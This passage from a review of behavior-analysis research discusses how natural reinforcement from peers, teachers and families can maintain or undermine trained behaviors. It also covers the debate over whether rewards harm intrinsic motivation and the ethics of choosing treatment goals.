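Later studies moved recruitment into ordinary school lessons. In *Teaching Elementary Students with Developmental Disabilities to Recruit Teacher Attention*, Craft, Alber and Heward (1998) used modeling, role play, error correction and praise to train four fourth-graders in their special education classroom. The students learned to show their work to the teacher two or three times a session and to say something like "How am I doing?" During spelling assignments in a general education classroom, they then recruited more often, received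 more praise, completed more of their worksheets and made fewer mistakes.

Alber, Heward and Hippler (1998), in *Teaching Middle School Students with Learning Disabilities to Recruit Positive Teacher Attention*, got similar results with older students, who also received more instructional feedback. Praise may have reinforced careful work, as the theory of recruitment holds. But students who showed a teacher unfinished work may also have learned of mistakes and corrected them, and students who planned to show their work may have taken more care from the start. Neither study separates these explanations, which matters for a claim about reinforcement, though hardly for a teacher who wants better spelling.

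Durand tested recruitment outside the school. The students learned to use their devices in school, but they also made requests in community settings, to people who had received no training. Their problem behavior decreased both there and in school. A student who can get a drink by pressing a button has less reason to scream for one, and a stranger is probably more willing to respond to the button. But the stranger can still refuse, and a shop assistant can't provide quiet for a student whose problem behavior was a way to escape noise.

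In terms of Herrnstein's relation, recruitment raises the rate of natural reinforcement that a given amount of good behavior earns, so it can help a behavior past its tipping point without changing the number of tokens. But recruiting is also a behavior and needs reinforcement. If a teacher answers "How am I doing?" with "not now" for a month, the student will stop asking, and the praise that depended on asking will stop too.

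### When nobody responds

Some behaviors that fail Ayllon and Azrin's relevance rule are too valuable to drop. In these cases, it is better to change how the people around the learner respond. Stokes and Osnes's tactic of modifying the consequences that support unwanted behavior applies here, because in many institutions the help these people give gets in the way of the trained behavior.

The boy Horner taught to use crutches lived among caretakers who were used to moving him in a wheelchair. The wheelchair took him to the same places without effort, so he had little reason to walk while it was available. Once the caretakers stopped offering it, getting to a meal or an activity reinforced walking, and Horner deliberately used such natural reinforcers to keep the boy on his crutches.

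*Visually Discriminated Behavior in a “Blind” Adolescent Retardate* (Stolz and Wolf, 1969) provides firmer evidence that unneeded help can suppress a skill. The learner was a 16-year-old boy with an intellectual disability. Doctors had diagnosed him as organically blind, and the people around him treated him as blind. After practice in telling visual stimuli apart, he chose correctly more often than chance, even with letters about a quarter of an inch high. The researchers also taught him to look at the experimenter's eyes when asked. This spread a little to situations where nobody reinforced it, but not to a neutral person.

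Other people had always helped the boy through the cafeteria line. When they stopped and he had to use his sight to serve himself, he soon did so. When the help resumed, he served himself much less. His eyesight and training were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the people around him. The limited spread of eye contact after training alone supports the same conclusion.

The risk of this method is that the boy misses lunch if the wheelchair is removed before he can manage the corridor. A practitioner has to establish the skill first, check that the learner can use it over the real distance and in the real crowd, and keep help available for bad days. The change also depends on the staff, because a kind new caretaker who fetches the wheelchair may unintentionally undo it in a week. Some studies of social skills have trained classmates to give praise, but this also depends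 on other people, and classmates change every year.

### Can rewards damage the interest that should take over?

Some psychologists object to contrived rewards because they think these rewards weaken the interest a teacher is counting on. They argue that a person who is paid for something enjoyable comes to see the payment as the reason for doing it, and does it less once the payment stops. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. If it were general, using contrived rewards to establish a behavior would always make it harder for natural rewards to maintain it.

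The first of these experiments was Edward Deci's, who reported in 1971 that paying college students to solve puzzles reduced the time they later chose to spend on puzzles, while praise increased it. In the best-known study, from 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise and gave the rest nothing. The certificate reduced later drawing only when it had been promised. A week or two later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9 percent of their free play time drawing, compared with about 17 percent for those who had received nothing and 18 percent for those who had been surprised.

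Deci and Richard Ryan explained such results with cognitive evaluation theory, which *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) describes. The theory assumes that people need to feel competent and that their actions are their own. A reward can show them that they have done well, which increases their interest, or it can make them feel controlled, which reduces it. Praise mostly informs, but it can feel controlling when a teacher uses it to pressure pupils. A prize promised just for taking part feels controlling and tells people almost nothing about how well they did.

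In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 experiments in a meta-analysis and concluded that rewards pose only a slight danger to intrinsic motivation. The one harmful arrangement they found was promising people a tangible reward regardless of how well they perform. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they argue that even then students like their schoolwork as much as before and spend only slightly less free time on it. They recommend rewarding students for solving problems, finishing work or reaching a set standard.

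Deci, Koestner and Ryan published a meta-analysis of 128 experiments in 1999 and found that rewards did much more damage to interest. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations. A negative value means that rewards reduced interest. The table compares the two positions on what people chose to do after the rewards ended.

| Reward | Cameron and Pierce | 1999 meta-analysis |
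|---|---|---|
| Praise | Increases interest | Increases it (*d* = 0.33) |
| Tangible, given as a surprise | No harm | No reliable effect |
| Tangible, promised for taking part | Slight harm | Harm (*d* = −0.40) |
| Tangible, promised for finishing | No harm | Harm (*d* = −0.36) |
| Tangible, promised for reaching a standard | No harm | Harm (*d* = −0.28) |

A *d* of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person spends less free time on the activity than about two thirds of unrewarded people. People's reported interest changed less than their behavior, and rewards for reaching a standard had no reliable effect on reported interest.

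Much of the disagreement comes from which experiments each side counted. Deci and colleagues left out tasks that people found boring, reasoning that a reward cannot undermine interest that does not exist, whereas Cameron and Pierce had pooled boring and interesting tasks. Deci's group also objected that the 1994 analysis included some measurements taken while the reward was still available and some comparisons with unsuitable control groups. Cameron and Pierce had excluded about 20 percent of the effects as outliers, compared with about 4 percent in the later analysis. Cameron and Pierce defended their broad question on the grounds that a teacher considering an incentive system first wants to know whether rewards disrupt interest at all.

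For activities that people already enjoy, the 1999 analysis is the better guide because it measured interest after the rewards had clearly ended, which is what matters in a handover. It assigned an effect of zero where a study did not report enough data, which would tend to make the harm look smaller. For dull activities, Cameron and Pierce have the stronger case. They cite a 1979 experiment by Vonnie McLoyd in which a reward that did not depend on performance increased motivation on a less interesting task. In 2001, Cameron's group separated dull tasks from interesting ones in a new meta-analysis and found that rewards increased later interest in the dull ones. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) responded to an account of that work by Cameron, writing that it appeared to repeat the earlier errors. The two sides still disagree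 about tangible rewards for finishing a task or doing it well.

The risk under dispute is usually lower at the start of a behavioral trap. A teacher rewards a withdrawn child for approaching other children because the child hardly ever does it, so there is little existing enjoyment to lose. The natural reinforcer may also lie outside the activity. A boy on crutches may walk to get his lunch even if walking doesn't interest him. Most of the experiments also gave people a reward during one short session, often without checking that it made them do more of the activity, so many of those rewards may not have been reinforcement in the behavioral sense. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effects of praise that is carefully thinned over months.

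Rewards are more likely to undermine a child's interest in the bait. The fifth-grader who sorted his baseball cards was doing it for fun, and a teacher who offered him a candy bar for every page of batting averages would repeat the felt-tip pen experiment with a child for whom losing interest would do the most harm. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, the American Federation of Teachers' column for its members, reports a survey in which 70 percent of young adults remembered elementary school teachers using candy as a reward. The column places the truth about rewards between the two camps, which is fair if that means the effect depends on the child and the task.

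Even a modest loss of interest could matter where natural reinforcement is only just sufficient. Suppose that rewards made playing with others 10 percent less reinforcing for the child in the worked example. Without the teacher, play would settle at 54 percent instead of 60, and the tipping point would rise from 20 to 24 percent. With a 20 percent loss, play would settle at 43 percent and the tipping point would be 33. With a loss of a little over 21 percent, play would die out. Nobody can convert the results of a puzzle experiment into a percentage like this, so a careful teacher uses praise where it works, saves tangible rewards mainly for things the child does not yet enjoy, and does not reward an existing interest such as baseball cards.

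## How can one tell that natural reinforcement has taken over?

Suppose a teacher stops praising a child for playing with others, and a month later the child still joins them in the sandbox every morning. The other children may now be reinforcing the play, which is how Baer and Wolf interpreted the Ingram study. But the child could also keep playing for a while because extinction is slow, because the child is following a rule, or because an adult is still rewarding the play and no one has recorded it.

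A short follow-up can miss slow extinction. In the earlier example, the child with the rich history of reinforcement would still be playing 45 percent of the time after a week without reinforcement. If the child's play normally varies by 15 points from day to day, an observer who returned then could mistake the decline for normal variation and report that the skill had lasted.

Instructions can keep a behavior going after it is no longer needed. In 1981 Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews compared college students who had been told to press a key slowly with students who had learned to do so from the payoffs. When slow pressing was no longer necessary, the students who had learned from the payoffs usually sped up, while those who had been instructed tended to keep pressing slowly.

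Observers may also miss rewards from outside the teacher's program, such as a father's interest when he asks every evening who the child played with.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| What keeps the child playing | When the teacher's praise stops | When the other children stop responding |
|---|---|---|
| The other children's responses | Play continues | Play declines |
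| Slow extinction | Play declines slowly | Play declines no faster |
| A rule | Play continues | Play continues, at least for a time |
| Unrecorded adult attention | Play continues while the attention does | Play continues |

Most studies withdraw only the teacher's praise, and all four explanations predict much the same short-term result. Varying the other children's responses would distinguish the explanations better, but researchers seldom do this.

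### Five forms of evidence

For years behavior analysts had no agreed test for a trap. In 1975 Baer and two colleagues presented a paper on behavioral traps in the preschool with the subtitle "A proposal for research". Eleven years later Frank Kohler and Charles Greenwood wrote that the field still understood traps too poorly to use them to support behavior after a program ends. They described five forms of evidence that would help to identify a natural contingency. Behaviorist Book Club's *Toward a technology of generalization*, a secondhand summary for practitioners, lists them roughly as follows:

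1. Before any treatment, the behavior and the suspected natural reinforcer rise and fall together.
2. They still rise and fall together after the treatment ends.
3. The natural reinforcer can increase the behavior by itself.
4. The behavior declines when the natural reinforcer is absent.
5. The behavior recovers when the natural reinforcer returns.

The two correlations are easy to collect by observation, but they are weak evidence of a cause. A girl's cheerfulness may explain both why she shares a lot and why she gets many invitations. Observers can improve on a correlation by recording what follows each act. If classmates respond warmly to half of a boy's offers to share and to half of everything else he does, sharing gets him no extra warmth, even if the class is friendly.

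Showing that a natural reinforcer can increase a behavior is more convincing, but it leaves open whether the reinforcer does so at the rate the setting normally supplies. An experimenter who arranges for classmates to admire a child's drawing ten times an hour learns little about a class where somebody admires it twice a week. Removing the natural reinforcer and then restoring it comes closest to a direct test. This applies the reversal design to the playmates instead of the teacher. If the behavior is trapped, it should rise and fall with the natural reinforcer and no longer with the teacher's praise.

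This test is awkward to run on children because few teachers would ask a class to ignore a lonely child for an experiment, and in the worked example the damage could last. If the playmates stop responding to the child with the lean history for one week and then resume, play recovers by itself. After two weeks it doesn't recover, because it has fallen below the tipping point. The experimenter therefore has to continue the test long enough to see a decline but end it while play can still recover.

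A gentler test would keep the company but break its link to the child's behavior. Playmates would join the child about as often as before, but at times that did not depend on the child's invitations. If the child then invited them less often, the link had been helping to maintain the inviting. The amount of company should stay about the same because a child who suddenly gets much more may stop inviting people simply from having had enough.

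### Cues as a rival explanation

In 1988 Kimberly Kirby and Warren Bickel reinterpreted the methods in Stokes and Baer's review in terms of stimulus control. A behavior is under stimulus control when it is more likely when particular cues are present, usually cues that were there when it was reinforced. On this reading, a child who learned to share with two classmates in a training room may share at recess because those classmates are there, even if nothing on the playground reinforces the sharing.

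Kirby and Bickel argued that stimulus control and reinforcement together underlie most cases of generalization, and that teachers should plan for both during training. Cues help explain why a behavior appears in a new place. Whether it is still there months later depends more on its consequences, because cues that no longer lead to reinforcement eventually lose their effect.

To test whether a behavior depends on particular cues or on its natural consequences, a researcher can change the cues and keep the consequences the same. If sharing disappears when two equally friendly strangers replace the familiar classmates, it depended largely on the familiar faces. Errors can also reveal the controlling cue. A child who greets the school nurse and the dentist but never a neighbor has probably learned to greet people in uniform, and even friendly neighbors cannot reinforce a greeting that does not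 occur.

Playmates are hard to classify because they supply cues and consequences at once. When two children are playing, each act is both a reply to the last one and a prompt for the next. Phillip Strain found in 1977 that withdrawn preschoolers became more sociable when a trained classmate approached them more often, and less so when the approaches stopped. Because an approach comes before the withdrawn child does anything, it may invite a response instead of rewarding one, even though the results look like the effect of removing and returning a natural reinforcer.

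### Polly and the play equipment

A 1968 case shows why it matters which behavior a researcher checks. Buell, Baer and two colleagues worked with Polly, a three-year-old with poor physical and social skills. Her teachers prompted her to use the outdoor play equipment and gave her attention when she did, partly for the exercise and partly because they expected it to bring her into contact with other children. Her use of the equipment rose from about 2 percent of the available time to nearly 70 percent.

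In two probes the teachers stopped making their attention depend on Polly's using the play equipment, and both times her use of it fell sharply. Most three-year-olds enjoy play equipment, so it offers natural reinforcement, but this was not enough to keep Polly using it. Meanwhile she was talking to and touching other children more, and playing with them more cooperatively. These behaviors kept developing even though the teachers' program had not targeted them.

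So the behavior the teachers had trained still depended on them, and only the social behavior that came with it looked trapped. This is compatible with Baer and Wolf's idea, because an entry response may no longer be needed once it has brought a learner into the group. A child who has made friends on the swings can follow them to the sandbox. Buell's group would have concluded that the treatment had no lasting effect if they had recorded only equipment use, and they would not have known that equipment use still needed the teachers' support if they had recorded only social play.

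The probes are good evidence that the teachers' attention affected Polly's use of the equipment, because her use changed with it more than once. The evidence about her social behavior is much weaker. Nobody varied how the other children responded to her, and a three-year-old who spends months at preschool is likely to talk and cooperate more anyway. It is also unclear whether the friendships would have survived if the teachers had withdrawn their attention for good, because the two probes were too short to show the effect of a long period in which she seldom went near the equipment where the children met.

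### Did the other children respond?

In *Training Prosocial Behaviors to Young Children*, Kohler and Fowler (1985) later recorded classmates' responses, which Buell's group had only inferred. They taught young girls to invite classmates to play and counted the invitations the girls received in return. Two of the girls also learned to use polite remarks in conversation. After training, these two received more invitations during free play, and they kept inviting others after the experimenters' rewards had ended. A third girl's classmates did not return her invitations, and she made fewer of them after her training ended.

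A trap would produce this contrast, which is more informative than the two successes alone would have been. Still, the girls may have differed in more than how their classmates responded. Perhaps the third girl invited people clumsily, or chose children who were already busy, so her classmates' indifference was as much a sign of the problem as its cause.

Kohler and Fowler then used an interdependent group contingency with the third girl and her classmates, in which everyone gets a reward only if the group as a whole meets a goal. The girl and her classmates began to exchange invitations, and some of this exchange continued after the contingency ended. This result makes it less likely that she simply lacked the ability to invite people. It does not isolate the effect of her classmates' responses, because the group reward also gave her a reason to invite them. Rewarding only the classmates,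 and only for responding to her, would have been a cleaner test. Kohler and Fowler concluded, with suitable caution, that reciprocity from peers may help invitations to last.

In 1987 Scott McConnell called this process entrapment and built an account of social skills training around it. Entrapment occurs when a student's new social behavior comes under the control of the reinforcement that peers naturally provide. Showing that the skill lasted is therefore not enough to establish entrapment, which also requires evidence about the peers. The definition also favors teaching behavior that peers are likely to reinforce. A polite sentence with good eye contact is a poor choice if ten-year-olds find it odd, even though adults may value it.

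In a study published in 1982, Berler, Gross and Drabman used coaching, modeling and rehearsal to train children with learning disabilities and poor social skills. The training took place apart from the peers who would have to respond to the children's new behavior. The children did better in role-played scenes, but the improvement did not carry over to their dealings with other children at school.

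This result is evidence against the training, but weaker evidence about traps. If the children never tried their new skills at school, they never made the entry response, and their classmates had nothing to reinforce. The trainer should then bring the school's cues into the lessons, as Kirby and Bickel would advise. If the children did try for a few days and met with indifference, the school was not a natural community for those skills, and the trainer should teach something the classmates welcome or change how they respond. An observer can tell these cases apart by counting attempts during the first week, but two months later the figure will be equally low in both.

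### Teachers who did not know the history

*An analysis of maintenance following functional communication training* (Durand and Carr, 1992) gives stronger evidence that a handover depends on what a learner can get from other people. Durand later gave the same kind of training to students with communication devices. Durand and Carr first assessed twelve children and found evidence that attention from adults kept their problem behavior going. They then matched the children by age, mental age and language level and divided them into two groups. One group learned to ask for attention, and the other received time-out, in which an adult briefly cuts off access to reinforcement after each misbehavior.

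Both treatments worked at first. The researchers then placed the children with teachers who knew nothing about their treatment. The children who had learned to ask continued to behave well, while those who had received time-out went back to their old behavior.

The comparison deals with several explanations that Polly's case leaves open. Getting older should have helped both groups, and so should a period of good behavior, since both groups had behaved well before they met the new teachers. The new teachers were not deliberately continuing a treatment, since they did not know there had been one. The assessment had also identified the relevant reinforcer in advance, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards what the children might be getting from the new teachers.

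Hansen, writing for the Hussman Institute for Autism, explains the difference by noting that any decent person will respond to a request for help, but only people who know a child's background are likely to use time-out. A new teacher who answers "Am I doing good work?" unknowingly continues the communication training, while one who turns to look when a child screams unknowingly undoes the time-out. This is hardly a fair comparison of the two teaching methods, because one treatment in effect continued and the other stopped. But a teacher planning a handover wants to know which treatment other people will keep up after the specialists leave.

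The experiment does not show that the new teachers' answers kept the children asking, because it did not compare teachers who answered requests with teachers who gave the same amount of attention regardless of requests. Time-out also taught the children no new way of getting attention, so the result may show the value of having any alternative to screaming more than the value of asking. Stimulus control may also explain the relapse. Children in the time-out group may have learned which adults used time-out and taken a new teacher as a cue that screaming was safe again. This explains less well why the other group's good behavior continued with adults who had never taken part in the training.

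### Testing persistence on purpose

In most of these studies, researchers wait to see whether a behavior lasts. David Wacker and colleagues proposed testing its persistence during treatment. In *The Long-Term Effects of Functional Communication Training*, Wacker, Schieltz and colleagues describe projects in which parents, with coaching, assessed their young children's destructive behavior and carried out the communication training at home. Destructive behavior fell by 90 percent on average, and the reductions often lasted. Wacker and colleagues interpret the results through behavioral momentum theory and argue that practitioners can work on maintenance explicitly by measuring how well a behavior withstands disruption.

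Wacker's group used this method in an experiment published in 2011. Eight young children, whose destructive behavior had been getting them out of tasks, learned to do part of a task and then ask for a break. From time to time, the researchers ran short sessions in which the children could not earn a break by working, asking or being destructive. They continued training until the children kept working and asking through these sessions without returning to their earlier levels of destruction. Then they tried other disruptions, such as introducing a new task or removing the device the children used to make requests. This method measures progress by how the children behave when the treatment fails, so a month of good behavior under ideal conditions is not enough.

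Failures of that kind are common. *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* points out that highly trained staff often start a treatment in controlled conditions and then pass it to homes and schools, where lapses are inevitable. Even a planned reduction in reinforcement can bring problem behavior back. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* (Briggs, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) examined 25 cases in which therapists reinforced requests less often. Destructive behavior returned in 19 of them, sometimes at a higher level than before treatment.

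The Resurgence as Choice theory explains such relapses with an extension of the matching law. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if a child's history gives screaming a value of 2 and asking a value of 18, screaming makes up 2 out of 20, or 10 percent, of the child's attempts to get attention. If people stop answering the child's requests and the value of asking drops to 2, screaming rises to 50 percent, even though its own value is still 2. A low rate of screaming during treatment may therefore reflect how well asking currently works, and be a poor guide to whether the child has given up screaming.

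In momentum theory, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* explains, reinforcers for other behavior in a setting also make a behavior more persistent there. Generous reinforcement for asking can therefore make screaming less frequent but harder to eliminate in the same room. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2018), in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory*, tried to reduce this effect by reinforcing destructive behavior less often during the initial baseline, reinforcing requests less often during treatment, and making the treatment longer. When they then stopped reinforcing requests, less destructive behavior returned than after the usual procedure. Because they made all three changes together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

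The same principle limits what a persistence test can show about a trap. A child may go on sharing through a bad week because the sandbox has wonderful toys, even if none of the other children ever responded to the sharing. Passing the test shows that a behavior is durable, but the durability could come from past training, the richness of the setting or the playmates. A test for a trap checks whether the behavior declines when the playmates stop responding and recovers when they start again. A short test can miss a trap, because a strongly established behavior may decline little in that time even if the playmates are its only current source of reinforcement.

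A practitioner may need both kinds of evidence. If a boy keeps asking politely for help during a week when a substitute teacher ignores him, his parents have reason to expect that he will keep asking when the next substitute comes. To judge whether he would keep asking through a whole year with the teacher who ignored him, they have to know whether she ever answers.

### How much evidence there is

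Much of the research on handovers uses single-case designs, which follow a few people closely and compare each person's behavior under different conditions. These designs can show that a treatment worked for those people, but they include too few people to show how often natural reinforcement takes over. *A Meta-Analysis of Functional Communication Training for Young Children with ASD* (Blair, Park and Risse, 2025) found 34 such studies of autistic children aged two to eight, with 79 children in total. Only 29.4 percent of the studies met the review's quality standards, mainly because the others had too few measurements in each phase.

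Few of those studies reported whether the gains lasted or spread. Most took place at home or at school, but therapists or researchers did most of the teaching. A good result at home is weaker evidence of a handover if a visiting therapist is still answering the child's requests. Functional communication training is one of the better-studied treatments in this area, so research on some other treatments probably has the same gap.

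Missing follow-ups do more harm because they aren't missing at random. A researcher whose results faded has less reason to write about maintenance, and a journal has less reason to print the paper. Suppose that traps take hold in half of all attempts, and that researchers publish 90 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures. Readers would see three successes for every failure. Nobody knows the real proportions, but null results such as Berler, Gross and Drabman's deserve more weight than their share of published results.

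The evidence for natural reinforcement is strongest for requests, where Durand and Carr compared two treatments that had both worked and then changed the teachers. For social play, the most informative observation is of one girl whose classmates did not invite her back. Researchers could get better evidence without asking any child to ignore another. In almost every study, some classmates fall ill, change schools or go on holiday. An observer who records both what the trained child does and how classmates respond can see whether the child's behavior changes when those classmates are away.

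## When does the everyday environment undo good behavior or maintain bad behavior?

Natural reinforcement can maintain bad behavior as reliably as good behavior. When a teacher withdraws contrived rewards, the learner's everyday setting may reinforce the behavior the teacher was trying to replace, even if the people supplying the reinforcement don't intend this.

### Peers who reward misconduct

In *The reinforcement of behavior in institutional settings*, Buehler, Patterson and Furniss (1966) recorded how inmates and staff responded to one another in institutions for delinquent children. Across three studies, social life there tended to reinforce delinquent responses and punish conforming ones. Approval for delinquency tended to be nonverbal, so staff who listened only to what the children said could easily have missed it.

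Staff may still be able to change this. Anderson and Noblit, in *Concerning the Labeling, Detention, and Treatment of Young Female Offenders*, cite a 1967 exploratory study by Ortega, who thought that staff largely determined whether a detention home encouraged delinquency. Alert, consistent staff supported good behavior and disapproved of delinquent behavior.

Observations like these show what follows misconduct, but not whether those consequences keep it going. Solomon and Wahler tested this in an elementary school classroom in 1973. At first, five disruptive pupils got attention from their classmates almost only when they misbehaved, and lost it when they settled down to work. The researchers then taught some of the classmates to ignore disruption and respond to better behavior. Disruption fell, so the classmates' attention had probably been helping to maintain it.

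Treating some pupils may also change the setting for the others. In 1972 Orin Bolstad and Stephen Johnson worked with the four most disruptive children in each of ten first- and second-grade classes. They rewarded three of the four for low rates of disruption and left the fourth untreated. The treated children became much less disruptive, and the untreated ones became calmer too. Perhaps the three treated classmates had stopped laughing and joining in when the untreated child misbehaved. The untreated children may also have calmed down because the teacher had more time for them or because they were getting used to school. Every class contained treated pupils, and some classes without any would have helped to separate these explanations.

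If the calm does spread, comparing treated pupils with their untreated classmates will understate the treatment's effect. Suppose a program cuts disruption by 50 percent in treated pupils and by 20 percent in their classmates. The comparison will show a benefit of only 30 percentage points. *The Effects of Classroom Interventions on Off-Task and Disruptive Classroom Behavior* (2016), a meta-analysis of programs for children with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found improvement among classmates in all eight studies that provided usable information about them. In two of these, disruption across the class fell by 52 and 36 percent. Some of the programs, such as classwide peer tutoring, involved the classmates directly, so not all of this improvement spread from the treated children.

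In deviancy training, adolescents reward one another's rule-breaking talk and behavior with laughter and approval (*How and when do peer deviant behaviours link to adolescent academic performance?*, 2026). In a 1996 study, the psychologist Thomas Dishion and colleagues filmed boys of 13 and 14 talking with a friend for 25 minutes. When both boys were delinquent, talk about breaking rules tended to get a laugh. Boys whose friendships followed this pattern became more delinquent over the next two years, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier behavior.

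Any program that brings troubled young people together runs this risk. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When interventions harm*, reported two controlled experiments in which peer-group programs appeared to increase problem behavior. *Substance Use Outcomes from Two Formats of a Cognitive-Behavioral Intervention* (2021) describes the follow-up of one such program, which randomly assigned young people to groups that taught self-regulation. Their interactions with their families improved, but one and three years later they were smoking more and their teachers reported more problem behavior. Both increases were larger where more deviancy training had occurred during unstructured moments between activities.

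Researchers still dispute how common such harm is. Bahr Weiss and colleagues reviewed the research in 2005 and found little evidence that group treatment generally makes antisocial youths worse. John Lochman's group later randomly assigned aggressive children to a structured program delivered either in groups or individually. Children improved in both formats, although teachers saw more improvement in those treated individually. Putting troubled children together can therefore reduce the benefit of a good program but does not cancel it out, and the time between activities needs as much supervision as the lessons.

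### Two people who train each other

Misconduct does not need an audience of peers. Gerald Patterson, one of the researchers in the 1966 institutional studies, went on to develop coercion theory, which explains how a parent and child can each reinforce the other's worst behavior. The theory relies on negative reinforcement, in which a behavior becomes more frequent because it ends something unpleasant. A typical exchange at a supermarket checkout might go as follows:

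1. A child asks for a chocolate bar, and the father says no.
2. The child whines, and the father says no again.
3. The child screams, and people in the line turn to look.
4. The father buys the chocolate.
5. The child stops screaming.

The chocolate reinforces the child's screaming, and the sudden quiet reinforces the father's giving in. On the next trip, the child is more likely to scream and the father is more likely to buy the chocolate. The child may also start screaming sooner, because asking and whining didn't work and screaming did. If the father shouts and the child goes quiet, that quiet reinforces his shouting. *When Being Bad Feels Good* (2024), a review of research on antisocial children, notes that in Patterson's account such exchanges also extinguish warm behavior.

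An example with invented numbers shows why the pattern is hard to break. Suppose the child screams for only one minute per shopping trip if the father gives in. If he refuses every time, the child screams for ten minutes on the first trip, then eight, six, four and two, and does not scream from the sixth trip on. Refusing leads to 30 minutes of screaming in total, and giving in leads to more than that after 30 trips. But on each of the first five trips, refusing leads to more screaming than giving in. A father who refuses twice and gives in on the third trip has sat through 18 minutes of screaming and then rewarded the child for persisting. This partial reinforcement may make his next attempt harder.

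James Snyder and Patterson tested part of the theory in 1995 by observing mothers and their young sons at home. The boys tended to use aggressive tactics in proportion to how often those tactics ended conflicts, compared with other tactics, as the matching law predicts. This is a correlation, but an experiment that Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo reported in 1999 also supports the theory. They randomly assigned some of 238 recently separated mothers to parent training. The training reduced coercive parenting, and the children of mothers whose parenting improved were better adjusted.

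A home can also fail to support good behavior when the parents aren't coercive. Richard Stuart found that the families of delinquents had fewer positive exchanges than the families of nondelinquents. He pointed out that a family may reinforce good conduct less than the community reinforces misconduct.

Staff and inmates can train each other in much the same way. For *Interaction Patterns Between Inmates and Staff in a Maximum Security Institution* (1978), Sanson-Fisher and Jenkins observed three staff members and five delinquent girls for 15 days. Staff and peers responded positively to most of what the girls did, good or bad. The girls responded well when staff chatted or sat passively, but often badly when staff tried to draw out better behavior, which staff seldom did. Sanson-Fisher and Jenkins suspected that the girls had trained the staff to stop trying. The staff may also have had other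 reasons, such as fatigue or low expectations.

### Parents whose new skills faded

Parents can learn to escape the coercive pattern and then return to it. In 1980 Robert Wahler reported on 18 mothers who had received parent training for problems with their children. Hostile exchanges between mother and child decreased during treatment but returned to about their earlier level over the following year. Wahler described many such mothers as insular, meaning that they had few contacts outside the family, mostly with relatives and officials, who often criticized them or made demands. On days when a mother had more contact with friends, she tended to treat her child less harshly.

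Such a setting could punish the new skills, although Wahler's figures do not show that anyone criticized the mothers for using them. A mother who calmly refuses a demand might get ten minutes of screaming, and then her own mother might tell her she is being cruel. If she gives in, both of them stop. Unpleasant visits may instead have left the mothers tired and irritable, whatever the visitor thought of their parenting, or a good morning with the child may have made it easier to go out and see a friend. In either case, a trainer who looked only at what happened between mother and child would have missed an important influence on whether the training lasted.

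Jean Dumas and Wahler reported in 1983 that parent training was more likely to fail if a mother was insular or her family was poor, and almost certain to fail if both were true. In 1992, Mark Dadds and Teresa McHugh tested whether more support would help single parents by adding sessions to the training in which a friend or relative learned to act as an ally. The added sessions brought no extra benefit, although parents who reported strong support from friends were more likely to do well. One trained ally may be too little to change a parent's everyday life, or parents who have good friends may differ in other ways that help.

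### Social traps and behavioral traps

When the father at the checkout gives in, he is also caught in what John Platt, a systems theorist at the University of Michigan, called a social trap. In *Social Traps* (1973), Platt used the term for situations in which an immediate reward leads people into a course of action that later harms them or their group. One person can be caught alone, as a smoker is. In a group trap, each person's gain adds to a shared loss. For example, when owners graze cattle on common land, each of them profits from adding another cow until the grass is gone. Platt used "fence" for the reverse, in which an immediate drawback keeps people from doing something that would benefit them later, such as saving for old age. The father also faces a fence, because refusing is unpleasant at first even though it would help later.

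Baer and Wolf's term "behavioral trap" describes how a setting maintains behavior, whether or not harm follows. A child who makes friends in the sandbox is in a behavioral trap but not a social one. Platt gives the example of a man who shoots a friend with a gun he "didn't know was loaded". This is a social trap but not a behavioral one, because it happens once and nothing maintains it. Smoking can be both if it starts with one cigarette among friends whose company then supports the habit.

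Platt also observed that self-maintaining patterns of behavior are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that a working society needs thousands of them. The harmful ones can be hard to break because they support one another. A gang member gets approval from the other members, the gang gets excitement from its rivals and the police, and neighbors may protect it. Over time, adult criminals may support it too. A youth worker who changes one of these sources of reinforcement still has to deal with the others.

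*Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* applies Baer and Wolf's concept of the behavioral trap, which originated in work with preschoolers, to people who kill in search of fame. It argues that isolation leaves such people with few competing reinforcers, while some online communities reward increasingly violent talk. It recommends drawing them away from these communities with behavioral activation, a treatment that gradually brings people back into contact with activities they enjoy. The account is theoretical, and it acknowledges that only a tiny fraction of people in these circumstances ever commit such an attack.

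### Who decides what is good for the learner?

Hardly anyone objects to helping a lonely child make friends. In other cases the teacher's choice of community is harder to defend, because the community may reward behavior that suits it better than the learner. Richard Winett and Robin Winkler made a related complaint in 1972, when they reviewed research on behavior modification in classrooms and concluded that it mostly taught children to be still, quiet and docile.

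In a more serious case, George Rekers and Ivar Lovaas reported in 1974 on their treatment of a boy, not yet five, whose behavior they considered too feminine. They argued that he would otherwise face ridicule and isolation, and that it was more realistic to change the boy than society. Baer and other behavior analysts criticized the study in the same journal in 1977, and in 2020 the journal published an expression of concern about it. Even if Rekers and Lovaas were right about how other children would treat the boy, that likely punishment is a poor reason to call his behavior a disorder.

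Behavior analysts' main answer to this problem is social validity, which Wolf set out in 1978. He argued that researchers should ask whether people value a treatment's goals, find its methods acceptable and are satisfied with its results. Wolf's colleagues did this at Achievement Place, a group home for young offenders in Kansas, where they asked the residents how they wanted staff to treat them and trained staff accordingly.

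Asking people is better than assuming, but the answer depends on whom you ask. Parents and teachers surveyed in 1974 might well have approved of what Rekers and Lovaas did. Researchers often did not ask. James Carr and colleagues found in 1999 that fewer than 13 percent of articles in the field's leading applied journal reported doing so.

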